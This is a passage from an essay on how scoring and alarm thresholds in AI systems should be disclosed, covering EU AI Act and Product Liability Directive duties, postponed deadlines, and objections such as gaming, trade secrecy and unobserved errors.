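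The provider of a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level, and the measures used, in the instructions for the deployer. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret the output. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Together, these duties give reviewers most of what they need to avoid being blamed for failures they had little control over.

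The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to disclose the threshold. The provider's technical documentation has to cover the main classification choices and what the system is designed to optimise, which should reveal any weighting of errors built into training, but the provider keeps this documentation for the authorities. A separate article lets people ask the deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them and the main elements of those decisions. A borrower who was refused a loan could argue that the threshold is one of those elements.

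A deployer that moves a threshold could also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if the change counts as a "substantial modification". A change within a range the provider planned for probably doesn't count, but one far outside it might. This gives providers a reason to state a range and deployers a reason to stay within it.

None of the duties on high-risk systems apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic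 than real and thinks that Brussels has mainly given itself more time.

Even in 2028 the Act will cover few of the cases in the table. It would cover SCHUFA if SCHUFA's scoring method meets the Act's definition of AI, which is less certain for a simple formula with twelve criteria. It would cover a sepsis alarm in a European hospital if the alarm needs outside approval as a medical device. British police searches and American hospitals are outside its territory. It exempts military and national security uses everywhere, and it doesn't classify a general chatbot as high-risk by default.

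The new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of carelessness. It treats software and AI as products and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court has to consider how the manufacturer presented it. Stated confidence could therefore itself affect whether a product is defective, because presenting an alarm as highly reliable raises the level of safety that buyers are entitled to expect.

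The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The delay to the AI Act limits this second presumption, because a patient injured in late 2027 won't be able to rely on accuracy duties that start in August 2028, although existing medical device rules may help.

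The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover a refused loan, which is a purely financial loss, or half an hour of police questioning after a false match. A hospital that sets a bad threshold would normally be sued under ordinary national law instead, because it isn't the manufacturer. Chatbots are the least certain case because the directive covers software, but under its preamble information is not a product, and a wrong dose from a chatbot seems to involve both. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so courts will have to settle this from the general rules.

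### What to disclose, and to whom

Rudner thought that scientists who make value decisions without noticing leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". His remedy was to be precise about which judgments they had made. For a threshold, that could be a one-page record containing

- the threshold in use, the date it last changed and the person who approved it
- the share of cases flagged, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value, at this threshold and at one on either side
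- what counts as a true case, and whether the figures count people or individual predictions
- how many false alarms the organisation accepts to avoid one miss
- any error costs that the developer built into the score.

The developer would fill in the last item and the deployer the rest. Staff who act on the label would need only one line beside it, such as "Of the last 480 patients with this alert, 58 had sepsis." A person affected by a decision needs to know whether the threshold determined the outcome. A lender could tell a refused applicant that the same application would have succeeded under the threshold used a month earlier, which a list of reasons about card balances would not reveal.

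Organisations could game these figures. A hospital can improve either its positive predictive value or its sensitivity by moving the threshold, so neither figure is very informative alone. Publishing both at several thresholds makes this obvious. Small samples also make the figures imprecise. With 58 true cases in 480 alerts, the underlying rate is probably between 10% and 15%. With 5 in 40, a typical month at that pace, it could be from about 5% to 26%, so a hospital shouldn't update the line on the screen too often.

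Publishing a threshold may also help the people being scored to game it. This is a serious objection for fraud detection, where a thief who knows the cut-off can keep each payment just below it. There the organisation could publish the error rates and show the threshold only to a regulator. The objection is much weaker for face searches, since a suspect can't adjust the score of a CCTV picture. For credit, it applies in part. Some ways to reach a published cut-off, such as paying off debts, are what the lender wants anyway. Others, such as moving a debt to an account the agency doesn't see, would make the score less informative for everybody.

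Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a threshold and its error rates than companies tend to suggest. A model's weights may be valuable to a competitor, but publishing these figures doesn't reveal them. In *Loomis* the secret was the method, and the company could have published how often its "high risk" label was right without revealing that method. A bank has a somewhat better case, because its cut-off shows competitors how much risk it will take. It could still tell each refused applicant whether the cut-off decided the outcome, and publish the number a year later.

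The hardest objection is that an organisation can't disclose errors it never observes. A lender sees which of its borrowers default, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to some of them at random. In the earlier example, the lender that earned 50 on a repaid loan refused 250 applicants with a default risk of 7%, because it would have lost an average of 16.50 on each. Lending to 100 of them would cost about 1,650, or 9% of its expected profit, and about 93 would repay. Few lenders would volunteer for that, and the experiment would leave about seven people with a debt they can't pay and a worse credit record.
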